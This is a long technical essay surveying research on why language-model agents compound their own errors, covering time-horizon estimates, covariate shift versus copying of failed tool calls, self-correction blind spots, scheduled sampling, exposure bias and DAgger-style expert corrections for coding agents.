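Working agents can complete some long tasks, which should be nearly impossible if their mistakes made further mistakes much more likely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, a time horizon of about 12 hours, and horizons have grown roughly exponentially across recent generations of models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with different treatments of the human completion times. The doubling time always changed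 by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A longer horizon shows that agents fail less often, but it doesn't show whether their failures are spread evenly over a task. Ord's half-life model assumes they are. Under that assumption, an agent with a one-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of failing in each hour of human work, and an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have about a 6% chance.

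In the reanalysis that led Ord to drop this assumption, Hamilton (2026) used a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution, which gives the chance of succeeding at a task of length t as

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

Here λ sets the overall level of risk, and k sets how the risk changes as the task goes on. Ord's model is the case k = 1. If k is below 1, an agent that has survived the early part of a task is safer in the later part. If k is above 1, the risk rises, as it would if self-conditioning dominated. The differences are large for tasks well beyond the horizon:

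| k | Risk during the task | Success at twice the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon | 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | rising | 14% | almost 0% | 2.1 |
| 1 | constant | 25% | 0.1% | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | falling | 35% | 6% | 6.6 |
| 0.37 | falling faster | 41% | 20% | 21 |

Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He concluded that models don't accumulate errors and get worse.

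A low k can arise even if the risk of failure never falls within any one task, because k describes how success differs between short and long tasks. Zhao's argument about mixing easy and hard tasks gives one reason, and Hamilton notes that length and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's data. The low k may therefore be compatible with self-conditioning, despite appearing to contradict it.

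Errors in the task lengths can have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If some "one-hour" tasks really take 20 minutes and others take three hours, success falls more gradually with the recorded length than with the true one, which looks like a falling risk. METR's tentative correction would lower the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. If the 50% horizon had been five times the 80% horizon, these changes would reduce the ratio to about three, which is what a constant risk predicts. METR stresses that both corrections are very uncertain and says it can't rule out that either should be zero.

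Odd failures on a few short tasks can also change the apparent pattern of risk on long ones. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

The quality of the fit also doesn't settle whether models err more after their own errors. METR normally uses a logistic curve, which describes how success falls with task length but makes no assumption about when in a task failures occur. Hamilton compared it with the Weibull curve on 14 language models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. When METR tested different curves on held-out groups of tasks, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, and the Weibull was close behind. The curves agree near the 50% horizon but diverge at high success rates. According to Ord, the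 Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's.

A model can also have a long horizon despite strong self-conditioning. METR measures a task by the time a person would need, whereas self-conditioning depends on what the model reads before each turn. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the model from its *harness*, the software that runs its tools and manages its history. A harness can summarise or discard earlier steps, so a model can work through a day-long task without rereading all its earlier mistakes.

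## Is the cause covariate shift or copying?

Suppose the yamllint agent makes its bad edit to linter.py, runs the tests, sees them fail, and then makes almost the same edit again. Covariate shift could explain this, because the agent's training contained no histories like this one and so it hasn't learned how to respond to one. Another possible explanation is *copying*. The bad edit is now in the agent's context, and language models tend to repeat what they have just read. Copying is one way self-conditioning might work.

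If covariate shift is the cause, any unfamiliar history should make mistakes more likely, even one that contains no mistakes, such as a correct but unusual route to the bug. The next mistake could be of any kind, and training the model on good actions from such histories should help. If copying is the cause, the model should repeat the particular mistake it has just read, even if its training included many similar histories, and even if the error message makes clear what went wrong.

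Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in a model's history, but this doesn't show whether covariate shift or copying causes the later errors. Each turn of their task had a new correct answer, so the models weren't simply repeating an old total. They may still have been imitating the pattern, following a run of wrong answers with another wrong answer. But a history full of wrong totals is also unlike most of what a model sees in training, so covariate shift could explain the errors too.

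### Student and teacher histories drift apart

Lauffer and colleagues measured covariate shift in coding agents directly. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had already trained on its trajectories. They collected 50 attempts per model on 10 randomly chosen software problems. They then used an embedding model to turn the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar histories getting similar lists.

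At each turn, they fitted a bell-shaped cloud (a multivariate Gaussian) to groups of ten histories. A cloud has a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes its spread and shape. The Fréchet distance between a student's cloud S and the teacher's cloud T is

FD = |μ_S − μ_T|² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½)

The first term measures how far apart the clouds' centres are, and the second measures how much the clouds differ in spread and shape. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30, and then kept rising steadily. The distance between random subsets of Claude's own attempts stayed very low, so ordinary variation between attempts doesn't explain the rise. Even students trained to imitate Claude ended up with histories unlike Claude's.

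This shows that covariate shift happens, but not that it causes mistakes, because the measurement doesn't relate distance to errors. A harmless early difference, such as opening the files in another order, remains in every later history. Failure can also cause the distance. A student that keeps rereading two files will have an unusual history because it is already stuck.

The yamllint transcript shows such a case. The student turned to linter.py three times, each time saying in nearly the same words that it wanted "to understand how the ignore functionality is used". It seems to have copied its earlier routine but not its error. After its out-of-range request for linter.py failed, it corrected the range, and the next time it turned to the file it used the correct range straight away.

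Loops of this kind are common. Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the failures of their 32-billion-parameter student. Among failures where the student never submitted a fix, GPT-5 attributed 58% to getting stuck in a loop. After their best training run, which included corrections on the student's own histories, the figure was still 54%. As a share of all failures, loops fell only from about 12% to about 10%. Most of the looping therefore remained after training that should reduce covariate shift, although a single round of training may not have removed much of the shift.

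### Teacher approval drops at the first wrong action

If unfamiliarity built up with every turn, we might expect the teacher to give lower and lower probabilities to the student's tokens, whether or not the student had made a mistake. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (Gui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in the retail part of τ²-bench, where an agent uses a shop's tools to serve simulated customers. A student with 4 billion parameters attempted 456 tasks, for a total of 5,856 turns. Each turn's score was the average log probability that a 30-billion-parameter teacher gave to the student's tokens. A high score means the teacher could easily have written the same thing.

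This average changed by only 0.07 over the first 13 turns. Gui and colleagues then found the first turn in each failed task where the student's action differed from the benchmark's reference solution. They subtracted the usual average for each turn number so that a general trend over the conversation couldn't produce the result. The teacher's approval was steady before the first wrong action, dropped at that action, and stayed lower afterwards.

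The drop was modest, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.30 across the 267 failed tasks with an identifiable first error. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a turn from before the error outscores a turn from after it only about 58% of the time. Some of the identified errors may have been legitimate alternatives to the reference solution, which would make the measured drop smaller than the true one.

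The result is compatible with the rising Fréchet distance, because a student's history can look less and less like the teacher's while the teacher would still rate the student's next action as acceptable. The first wrong action therefore seems to matter more than the number of turns, at least for conversations of this length.

It doesn't follow that the wrong action caused what came after. A hard turn could both lower the teacher's score and lead the student into an error. After the error, the scores may be lower because the student chose worse actions, or because the situation was unfamiliar to the teacher too and it scored reasonable actions badly. Copying could produce the same drop if the student kept repeating an action to which the teacher assigned a low probability.

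### Small models repeat calls that have just failed

To test for copying, one can put a failed action into the history and see whether the model becomes more likely to write it again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, did this with tool calls. Let C be the history before the attempt, a the call that fails, and o the error message. The *corrective gain* is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

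G is positive if the record of the failure makes the model less likely to write the same call again, as it should, and negative if the record makes the model more likely to repeat it.

Recording a failure adds two things to the history: the text of the call, and the news that it didn't work. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply n, which acknowledges the call without indicating whether it succeeded:

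surface-form term = log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)

semantic term = log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, n)

The two terms add up to −G. The surface-form term is the effect of having the call in the history, and the semantic term is the further effect of showing the model that the call failed. In a model that learns from error messages, the semantic term should be large and negative.

Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools for things like files, contacts and calendars. Each failed call differed from a correct one by a single error, such as a missing argument or a pluralised tool name, and all the models were given the same failed calls. G was negative for all six models and averaged −1.03 per token of the call, which multiplies the odds of each token by about 2.8. When the model had to choose among four candidate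 calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failed attempt to 0.54 after it.

The surface-form term accounted for 83% of the effect. The semantic term was small, and on tool calls it had the wrong sign, meaning the error message made the failed call slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second test, on repairing short Python programs, error messages pushed the models away from the faulty program, but far too weakly to outweigh the copying.

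When Gumaan expanded the error message to name the argument the model should have used, the probability of the model repeating the failed call barely changed. After the same call had failed twice, the model was even more likely to repeat it. In one free-running attempt, a half-billion-parameter model made the same rejected file-writing call five times in a row.

Copying also raises the probability of the correct call, which usually shares most of its text with the failed one. But the failed call's probability rose much more. When the history recorded the failure of a *different* wrong call, the model was far less likely to produce the original one, so the effect depends largely on the exact text of the call in the history.

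This is good causal evidence for copying, because the histories differed only in the record of the attempt. But the models were tiny by 2026 standards, and their results varied a lot. When each model always wrote its most likely next token, the smallest repeated the failed call exactly on 43% of items, while Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion) never did. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model. Extending the overall trend gives an effect of zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on the figure.

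Larger models also repeat themselves, though the reason is less clear. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, when planning one step at a time, repeated a tool call with identical arguments in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks. It often did so immediately after the call had failed or returned nothing. The model could have been copying its earlier call, or it may have failed to find a better action. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) proposes that agents copy their own earlier replies as if they were worked examples, and links this to attention from one reply to the matching positions in earlier ones.

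### Copying matters less when the mistake was likely anyway

The models in Gumaan's first study would probably not have made most of the failing calls on their own. A follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026), shows how much this matters. It measured corrective gain in eight small models playing Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Connect Four and Othello. Again, recording an illegal move made it more likely on average. But only four of the eight models clearly showed the effect, and in Llama 3.2 recording the move made it less likely. For moves that were legal but losing, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

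The direction of the effect depended on how likely the model initially was to play the move. Moves with a probability below 1% became more likely once they were in the history. When the model always picked its most likely output, it never played these moves before the failure but played them 22% of the time afterward. Moves with a probability above 30% became less likely, and the rate at which the model played them fell from 91% to 38%.

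Writing a move into the history mostly erased the models' earlier preferences. Going by the average relationship (a slope of 0.18 between log probabilities per token), a move that had been 100 times as likely as another was only about twice as likely once both had failed. Any change to the history would flatten preferences somewhat. But the models kept most of their preferences when the record described the failure without writing out the move (a slope of 0.75), so the text of the move caused much of the flattening.

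An agent's own mistakes are actions that it was already fairly likely to take. The record of failure made the model less likely to repeat such moves, but it still repeated 38% of them. Those repeats may not be due to copying. The model may have chosen the same bad move again because it still looked like the best one. The jump from 0.06 to 0.54 on tool calls therefore probably overstates how much copying contributes to real loops, although Gumaan hasn't tested this for tool calls.

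In the games study, Gumaan also traced where in training the effect arises, using the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an openly released model with a version available from each stage of training. The base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

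| Version of OLMo 2 1B | Corrective gain per token | Surface-form term | Semantic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.52 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.42 | +0.28 | +0.14 |
| After DPO | −0.12 | −0.23 | +0.35 |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.35 |
| Final model | −0.17 | −0.20 | +0.37 |

The base model already repeats failed moves, which supports Sinha and colleagues' suggestion that self-conditioning comes from learning to continue text. Most of the improvement came with DPO, after which the corrective gain was no longer clearly different from zero. DPO removed the copying but did not teach the model to use the feedback. After DPO, the model was more likely to repeat a move when told it had failed than when given a neutral reply.

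Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing, which seems to be evidence against the idea that it protects thinking models from their own errors. But little of the effect remained by that stage, and the training did not involve these games. The test also covered only one small model and 60 game positions. The improvement might come from the particular preference data rather than from DPO itself.

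### Models correct a user's error but not their own

If only the text in the history mattered, as copying implies, it should make little difference whether the model or the user wrote the mistake. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by placing the same error in either the model's reply or the user's message. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's reply already begins with the answer 3, which the model can correct or leave. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the answer 3. The test also used longer mathematics problems with a faulty solution.

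Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as the relative drop in a model's accuracy when the error is its own rather than the user's. If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot would be 65% (1 − 28/80). The average across 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%. In reasoning models it was small, and sometimes slightly negative.

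The models were often able to correct the error, since they did so when it came from the user. Adding "Wait" after the model's own error reduced the blind spot by 89%. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Tsui also found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes its own text from the user's. Shifting the activity along this direction, towards the user's text, made both models correct themselves more often.

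Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in four ordinary fine-tuning datasets contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might signal a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. A model trained on the ordinary data gets many examples of an assistant correcting a user but few of an assistant correcting itself. This is a form of covariate shift, which fits the result better than pure copying does. Fine-tuning a model on examples that contained corrections narrowed the gap, as covariate shift would predict.

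Tsui acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The model continues its own reply in one condition and starts a new one in the other, so the effect of who made the error can't be separated from the effect of where it appears. An agent usually encounters its mistake in a third position, in a finished turn followed by a reply from the environment. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) changed the role label on the text containing the error and also concluded that the role matters most, but it treats the effect of "Wait" as incidental.

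The planted errors also exaggerate the size of the problem. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models could therefore have corrected at least that share of their own errors, but they may not have known the right answer for the rest. Nam and colleagues found that a wrong answer suggested by the user also lowered performance, so errors are not harmless just because they come from the user.

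### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Experiments have shown copying only in small models, and mostly for mistakes those models would not have made themselves. The evidence for covariate shift comes from larger models and more realistic tasks, but the measurements of agents are only correlations. Tsui's fine-tuning result comes closer to showing a cause, though on short problems without tools. Covariate shift probably better explains why capable agents handle their own mistakes badly, but copying may contribute to some of the loops.

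If the problem is covariate shift, the remedy from imitation learning is to train the student on good actions to take after its own histories. Removing mistakes from the history before the model reads it should then help only if the edit makes the history more like the training data.

If the problem is copying, training on more histories with mistakes in them will help only if the training target after a failed call is a different call. A model trained on trajectories full of repetition will learn to repeat. This is why Lauffer and colleagues discarded any trajectory in which the agent took the same action three times in a row, even if it went on to fix the bug. Copying can also be reduced without training, by keeping the failed call out of the history or preventing the model from writing it again. Gumaan tested versions of both.

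Neither remedy helps an agent that repeats a mistaken action because the action still seems best to it. That agent needs to learn which action is better, or at least that this one is bad. DAgger could help with all three problems, so we couldn't tell from its success alone which one the agent had.

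## Why did scheduled sampling not solve the problem?

Researchers worried about exposure bias long before anyone built agents from language models. A model that writes captions or translations usually learns by *teacher forcing*, which means it predicts each word of a human-written text (the *reference*) from the words before it in that text, never from words the model itself produced. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed a simple remedy called scheduled sampling.

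### How scheduled sampling works

The method goes through each reference text one token at a time:

1. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, based on the history so far.
2. Training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the reference.
3. A weighted coin decides which token joins the history. With probability ε it is the reference's token, and otherwise it is one the model has chosen.
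4. The model moves to the next position and repeats these steps.

An untrained model's choices are almost random, so ε starts high and falls as training goes on. Bengio and colleagues suggest three schedules for its value at update i:

- linear: ε = max(ε_min, k − ci)
- exponential: ε = k^i, with k below 1
- inverse sigmoid: ε = k / (k + exp(i/k)), with k at least 1

With a large k, the inverse sigmoid stays close to 1 for a long time and then drops. It passes one half after k ln k updates, or about 6,900 for k = 1,000.

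The main test was writing captions for photographs. Scheduled sampling raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures how many runs of up to four words a caption shares with human ones, from 28.8 to 30.6. An entry that used the method came first in a major captioning competition that year. Scheduled sampling also raised the score of a model that analyses sentence grammar, from 86.5 to 88.1.

In the captioning experiment, a model trained only on its own words, with ε at zero throughout, scored just 11.2 on BLEU-4. Another model received random words in place of its own and scored 29.2, so some of the benefit of scheduled sampling came from noise in the history rather than practice with the model's own mistakes. Noise accounts for about a fifth of the gain in BLEU-4, but over half of the gain in CIDEr, another measure of caption quality.

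### The target may not fit the history

Scheduled sampling puts some of the model's own words in the history but still uses the reference word at each position as the target. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk".

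The same thing would happen to a coding agent. Suppose the reference trajectory for the yamllint bug opens config.py and then edits the faulty lines, but the student opens linter.py instead. Scheduled sampling applied to whole turns would train the student to edit config.py, which it hasn't read.

Like DAgger, scheduled sampling uses the model's mistakes only as context. But DAgger's targets are chosen for the history that the student reached, whereas scheduled sampling's targets come from a text written before the model made the mistake. Ranzato and colleagues explain that text generation couldn't simply use DAgger because it is generally intractable to work out the best next word after whatever words the model has produced.

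### A language with two sentences

Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that more data doesn't fix the problem. To see why, suppose a language contains only two texts, AA and BB, which are equally common. The model has already learned to start with A or B equally often, and training replaces half of the first tokens with the model's own samples.

If the model sees an A that came from the reference, the target is always A. If it sees an A that it sampled itself, the reference could be either AA or BB, so the target is A only half the time. These two cases are equally common, so the best fit to the training data is

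P(A after A) = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

The true probability is 1. A model that fits this training perfectly will write AB or BA a quarter of the time, although neither exists in the language. Teacher forcing and DAgger would both give the right probability. DAgger would do so because its teacher always gives A as the next token after an A, no matter where that first A came from.

For any language of two-token texts, the best fit is

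Q(x₂ | x₁) = ε P(x₂ | x₁) + (1 − ε) P(x₂)

where P is the true distribution and Q the model's. The last term ignores the first token. As ε falls to zero, which is where the schedules can take it, the model learns only how common each token is at each position. Huszár compares this to a simple counter that keeps track of the position and pays no attention to the words. Such a model does cope better with its own mistakes, but only because it no longer uses its history.

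Bengio and colleagues saw something like this in a speech experiment, where a model labels each short slice of a recording. Even when given the correct previous labels, the model trained only on its own labels got 34.6% of slices wrong, compared with 15.0% for the teacher-forced model. When both had to rely on their own previous labels, the model trained that way did better, with 35.8% errors against 46.0%. They suggest that it had learned to ignore the earlier labels and rely on the audio. That works for speech because the recording contains most of the information needed to label it. A photograph doesn't determine the fifth word of its caption, which probably helps explain why the same training did so badly on captioning.

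Huszár guesses that scheduled sampling improved captions because training stopped before the model reached the flawed optimum. Later results on translation fit this guess. Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2019), in *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation*, fine-tuned models on three translation tasks. Scheduled sampling changed the BLEU score by less than 0.4 points either way when ε fell during training, but lowered it by 4.0 to 4.9 points when ε was fixed at one half.

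Xu and colleagues then changed the target. Their method has the model write a whole translation, then matches each reference word to the places in that translation where it fits best. This raised scores by 0.5 to 1.0 points without any schedule, which suggests that the harm came from badly placed targets rather than from the model's own words in the history. But their method also kept training on the correct histories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the targets.

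Scheduled sampling is also awkward for transformers, the design behind today's language models. Teacher forcing lets a transformer train on every position of a text at once. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that in scheduled sampling, each sampled token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to produce them in order. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) uses a common workaround, running the model once to get its predictions and again to train on a history that includes some of them.

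### Scoring the whole text instead

Ranzato and colleagues avoided the misplaced targets by dropping word-by-word targets. In their method, MIXER, the model writes a text and then receives a reward based on the text's similarity to the reference. This is an early form of the reinforcement learning now used to train agents.

Reinforcement learning from scratch made no progress, because a model choosing from thousands of words at every step almost never produces a good sentence by chance. MIXER therefore starts with teacher forcing. It then applies reinforcement learning to only the last two or three words of each text, then to the last four to six, and so on until it covers the whole text.

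| Task | Measure | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | ROUGE-2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| German–English translation | BLEU-4 | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions | BLEU-4 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

MIXER did best on all three tasks, while scheduled sampling made the summaries worse. But MIXER also trained directly on the measure used to test it, so these results don't show that exposure bias was the problem. When the reward was ROUGE-2, MIXER's summaries had a BLEU score of 5.8, lower than the 8.2 from teacher forcing. At least part of MIXER's gain may therefore have come from training on the test measure.

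### How much harm did exposure bias do?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, doubted that exposure bias mattered much. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles with teacher forcing and had it continue both real passages and passages it had written. If exposure bias were serious, the model should continue the real passages much better than its own, and the gap should widen as the passages get longer.

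On most automatic measures, the model's continuations of real passages scored only about 1% better than its continuations of passages it had written itself, and the gap didn't grow as the passages lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters scored the quality of continuations of 60-token passages at 3.61 out of 5 when the passage was real and 3.59 when the model had written it. Scrambling the words of a real passage did more harm, lowering the BLEU score by 6–9%, but this effect faded as the model kept writing. He et al. call this *self-recovery*.

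Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They had GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens, and used a second copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, as a stand-in for a perfect model. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed on real text and on text the first model had written. They attributed the extra disagreement on the model's own text to exposure bias.

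When the model always chose its most likely next token, its total error was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation. The excess was 39% when it sampled from its probabilities and 25% when it sampled more randomly. Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as nearly quadratic, but a 61% excess is tiny compared with the quadratic bound, which at this length allows an error hundreds of times larger than the minimum. The stand-in for the perfect writer was also only another small model, and its predictions may have been poor on text as strange as some of GPT-2's.

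The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The study by He and colleagues used sampled text and short passages. If the excess grows steadily with length, as Arora and colleagues report, then 39% over 512 tokens would be about 5% over the first 60. The largest excesses came from methods that favour likely tokens, and those often made GPT-2 repeat itself, as when it wrote over and over that the British and the Americans had broken a blockade. The repetition could come from copying as much as from the model's unfamiliarity with its own text.

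Evidence from translation also suggests that accumulating errors have a real but modest effect. The second half of a machine translation is often worse than the first, and many researchers blamed accumulating errors. Wu, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) by training models to write translations backwards, from the last word to the first. In English, German and Chinese, the left half of the sentence was still better, even though the model wrote it last. In Japanese, the right half was better whichever direction the model wrote in. Much of the difference therefore comes from the structure of the language.

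Wu and colleagues also gave the models the correct preceding words during the test. In English-to-Chinese translation, this raised the BLEU score by 1.7 points for the half of the translation written first and by 2.6 points for the half written second. The larger gain in the half written second suggests that errors do accumulate, although the correct words also show the models the wording of the reference translation, and BLEU measures how closely the output matches that wording.

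Exposure bias seems to do more harm when the input is unfamiliar. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models on medical text and tested them on other subjects, including law and film subtitles. About a third of the translations were fluent but unrelated to the source. One model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it." Further training with a reward for the whole sentence reduced the share of these translations from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another. On medical text, where such translations were rare, this training barely changed the BLEU score.

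Wang and Sennrich also found a likely reason. On unfamiliar subjects, the teacher-forced model assigned higher probability to the words of the correct translation than to those of a random medical sentence, but only for the first few words. After that, it assigned about the same probability to each next word of either sentence, given the words before it, so its predictions would do little to correct a translation that had started wrong.

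All these experiments used models that are small and old by today's standards, and none involved tools or replies from an environment. It is also easier to carry on after a mistake in ordinary prose. A model that invents a detail in a biography can still write a sensible next sentence, but a coding agent that has edited the wrong file can't fix the bug by continuing sensibly from there.

### Where the method survives

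Scheduled sampling makes more sense when the correct next step doesn't depend much on what the model has predicted so far. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a fast substitute for a nuclear accident simulator. The model forecasts ten quantities, such as pressure and water level, in 15-minute steps over 72 hours. If its forecast for noon is slightly off, the simulator's value for 12:15 is still a sensible target, and training on that target teaches the model to correct its error. The model also receives the actual times at which pumps and other safety systems start or stop, which help keep its forecasts close to the simulator's results.

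In tests on 1,100 new accidents, the median R² was 0.947, where 1 is a perfect forecast. Errors still accumulated, and in 3.8% of cases the forecast was worse than predicting each quantity's average. Jeong and colleagues also trained a model with teacher forcing, but they changed other settings too, so the results don't show how much scheduled sampling helped. *SMORE* (Li, Li and Pan, 2026) uses scheduled sampling in a similar way for models of waves and fluids.

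Even in physics, the true next state can be a poor training target once the model has made an error. In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly, so the true next state may be far from the one that would follow from the model's prediction. Teutsch and Mäder (2022), in *Flipped Classroom*, found that scheduled sampling could make training on such systems stop too early. They got better forecasts by reversing the schedule, starting with more of the model's own predictions and increasing the share of true values.

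Recent papers still treat exposure bias as a problem for language models. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning cannot remove it, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, warns that fine-tuning is especially vulnerable to it when the training texts differ sharply from what the model will write. But mixing the model's own predictions into training can still hurt performance. *S²LMR* (2026) trains a model to find a chain of relevant passages in a long document, choosing each passage in light of the earlier ones. Training on the model's own imperfect choices worked about as well as training on correct ones for documents of the length used in training, but noticeably worse for longer documents. The paper attributes this to noise in the training signal.

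*SOAR* (2026), a method for models that generate images by gradually removing noise, cites scheduled sampling as a predecessor, but it lets the model drift off course and then trains it on a correction for the state it has reached. A stronger language model can now provide such corrections for a language-model agent, which makes DAgger possible where Ranzato and colleagues had only a reference text.

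## Does DAgger work for language-model agents?

In the original DAgger, the student acts at every turn and the teacher only records what it would have done. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer) gives two reasons why this is awkward for language models. The teacher's answers don't form a complete attempt, so nobody can run a coding project's tests on them to find out which were good. They also take more computation, because the teacher must reprocess the history for each answer, whereas a model continuing its own attempt can reuse most of its earlier computation. Two groups have adapted DAgger to coding agents in different ways.

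### One handover from student to teacher

Lauffer and colleagues call their version *on-policy expert corrections*. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. Let the student work on the task until that turn.
3. Pass the history to the teacher in the format the teacher expects, without telling it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
4. Let the teacher finish the task.
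5. Keep the trajectory only if the fix passes all the tests and the trajectory isn't too repetitive.
6. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's turns, with the student's own turns in the history but masked from the loss.

These trajectories end in a fix that the researchers can test. But only the teacher's first turn follows a history that the student wrote by itself. By the teacher's tenth turn, much of the history is the teacher's work, and the student may rarely reach a similar one on its own. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's no-regret guarantee therefore doesn't carry over. The teacher also never shows what to do after more than about 30 student turns, although some attempts run to 80 turns.

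### A coin toss at every turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger. They get an action from the teacher at every turn, then choose at random, with weighted odds, whether to execute that action or the student's. The teacher's action becomes a training target either way.

Suppose the yamllint student makes its bad edit to linter.py on turn 3, and the teacher acts from turn 4 onwards. Either method could produce this attempt, but they would train on different parts of it:

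| Turn | Who acts | Action | Target with one handover | Target with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | student | searches the code for "ignore" | none | search for "ignore" |
| 2 | student | opens linter.py | none | open config.py |
| 3 | student | edits linter.py | none | open config.py |
| 4 | teacher | undoes the edit | undo the edit | undo the edit |
| 5 | teacher | fixes config.py | fix config.py | fix config.py |
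| 6 | teacher | runs the tests and submits | run the tests and submit | run the tests and submit |

Neither method trains the student to reproduce its own turns or the environment's replies. Both the single handover and the coin toss teach the student to undo the bad edit, but the coin toss also teaches it what to do instead of making that edit. If the final fix failed the tests, Lauffer and colleagues would discard the whole attempt, while Li and colleagues would keep it because they require only that the agent submit a valid patch.

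Li and colleagues train in five rounds of 512 tasks. The teacher takes every turn in the first round, about 80% of turns in the second and about 60% in the other three. Even in those last three rounds, the student has only about a 1% chance (0.4^5) of taking all of any given five consecutive turns, whereas in real use it takes every turn. The histories therefore contain isolated student mistakes, but few of the long runs of mistakes that compounding would produce. This version also loses DAgger's guarantee, because the teacher's share stops at 60% instead of shrinking to zero, and the student trains only on each new batch instead of on all the data so far.

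### Results with one handover

Before any corrections, the 32-billion-parameter student of Lauffer and colleagues had trained on 2,000 complete trajectories from its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Further training gave these scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Further training of the 32B student | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete teacher trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete teacher trajectories | 39.0% |
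| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete teacher trajectories | 40.0% |
| The 40.0% recipe, without masking the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The 40.0% recipe, without removing repetitive trajectories | 36.4% |

The fairest test of the corrections compares the 40.0% run with the 36.0% run, since both used about 3,000 trajectories. The 4-point gap amounts to 20 of the 500 issues. Its standard error would be about 3 points if each model had been tested on its own random sample of issues. It is probably smaller here, because both models were tested on the same issues, but the gap is still not decisive. The evaluation set-up can also change a score by as much as the corrections did. Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4% for SWE-smith-LM-32B, a model trained on about 5,000 complete teacher trajectories, but its developers had reported 40.2%.

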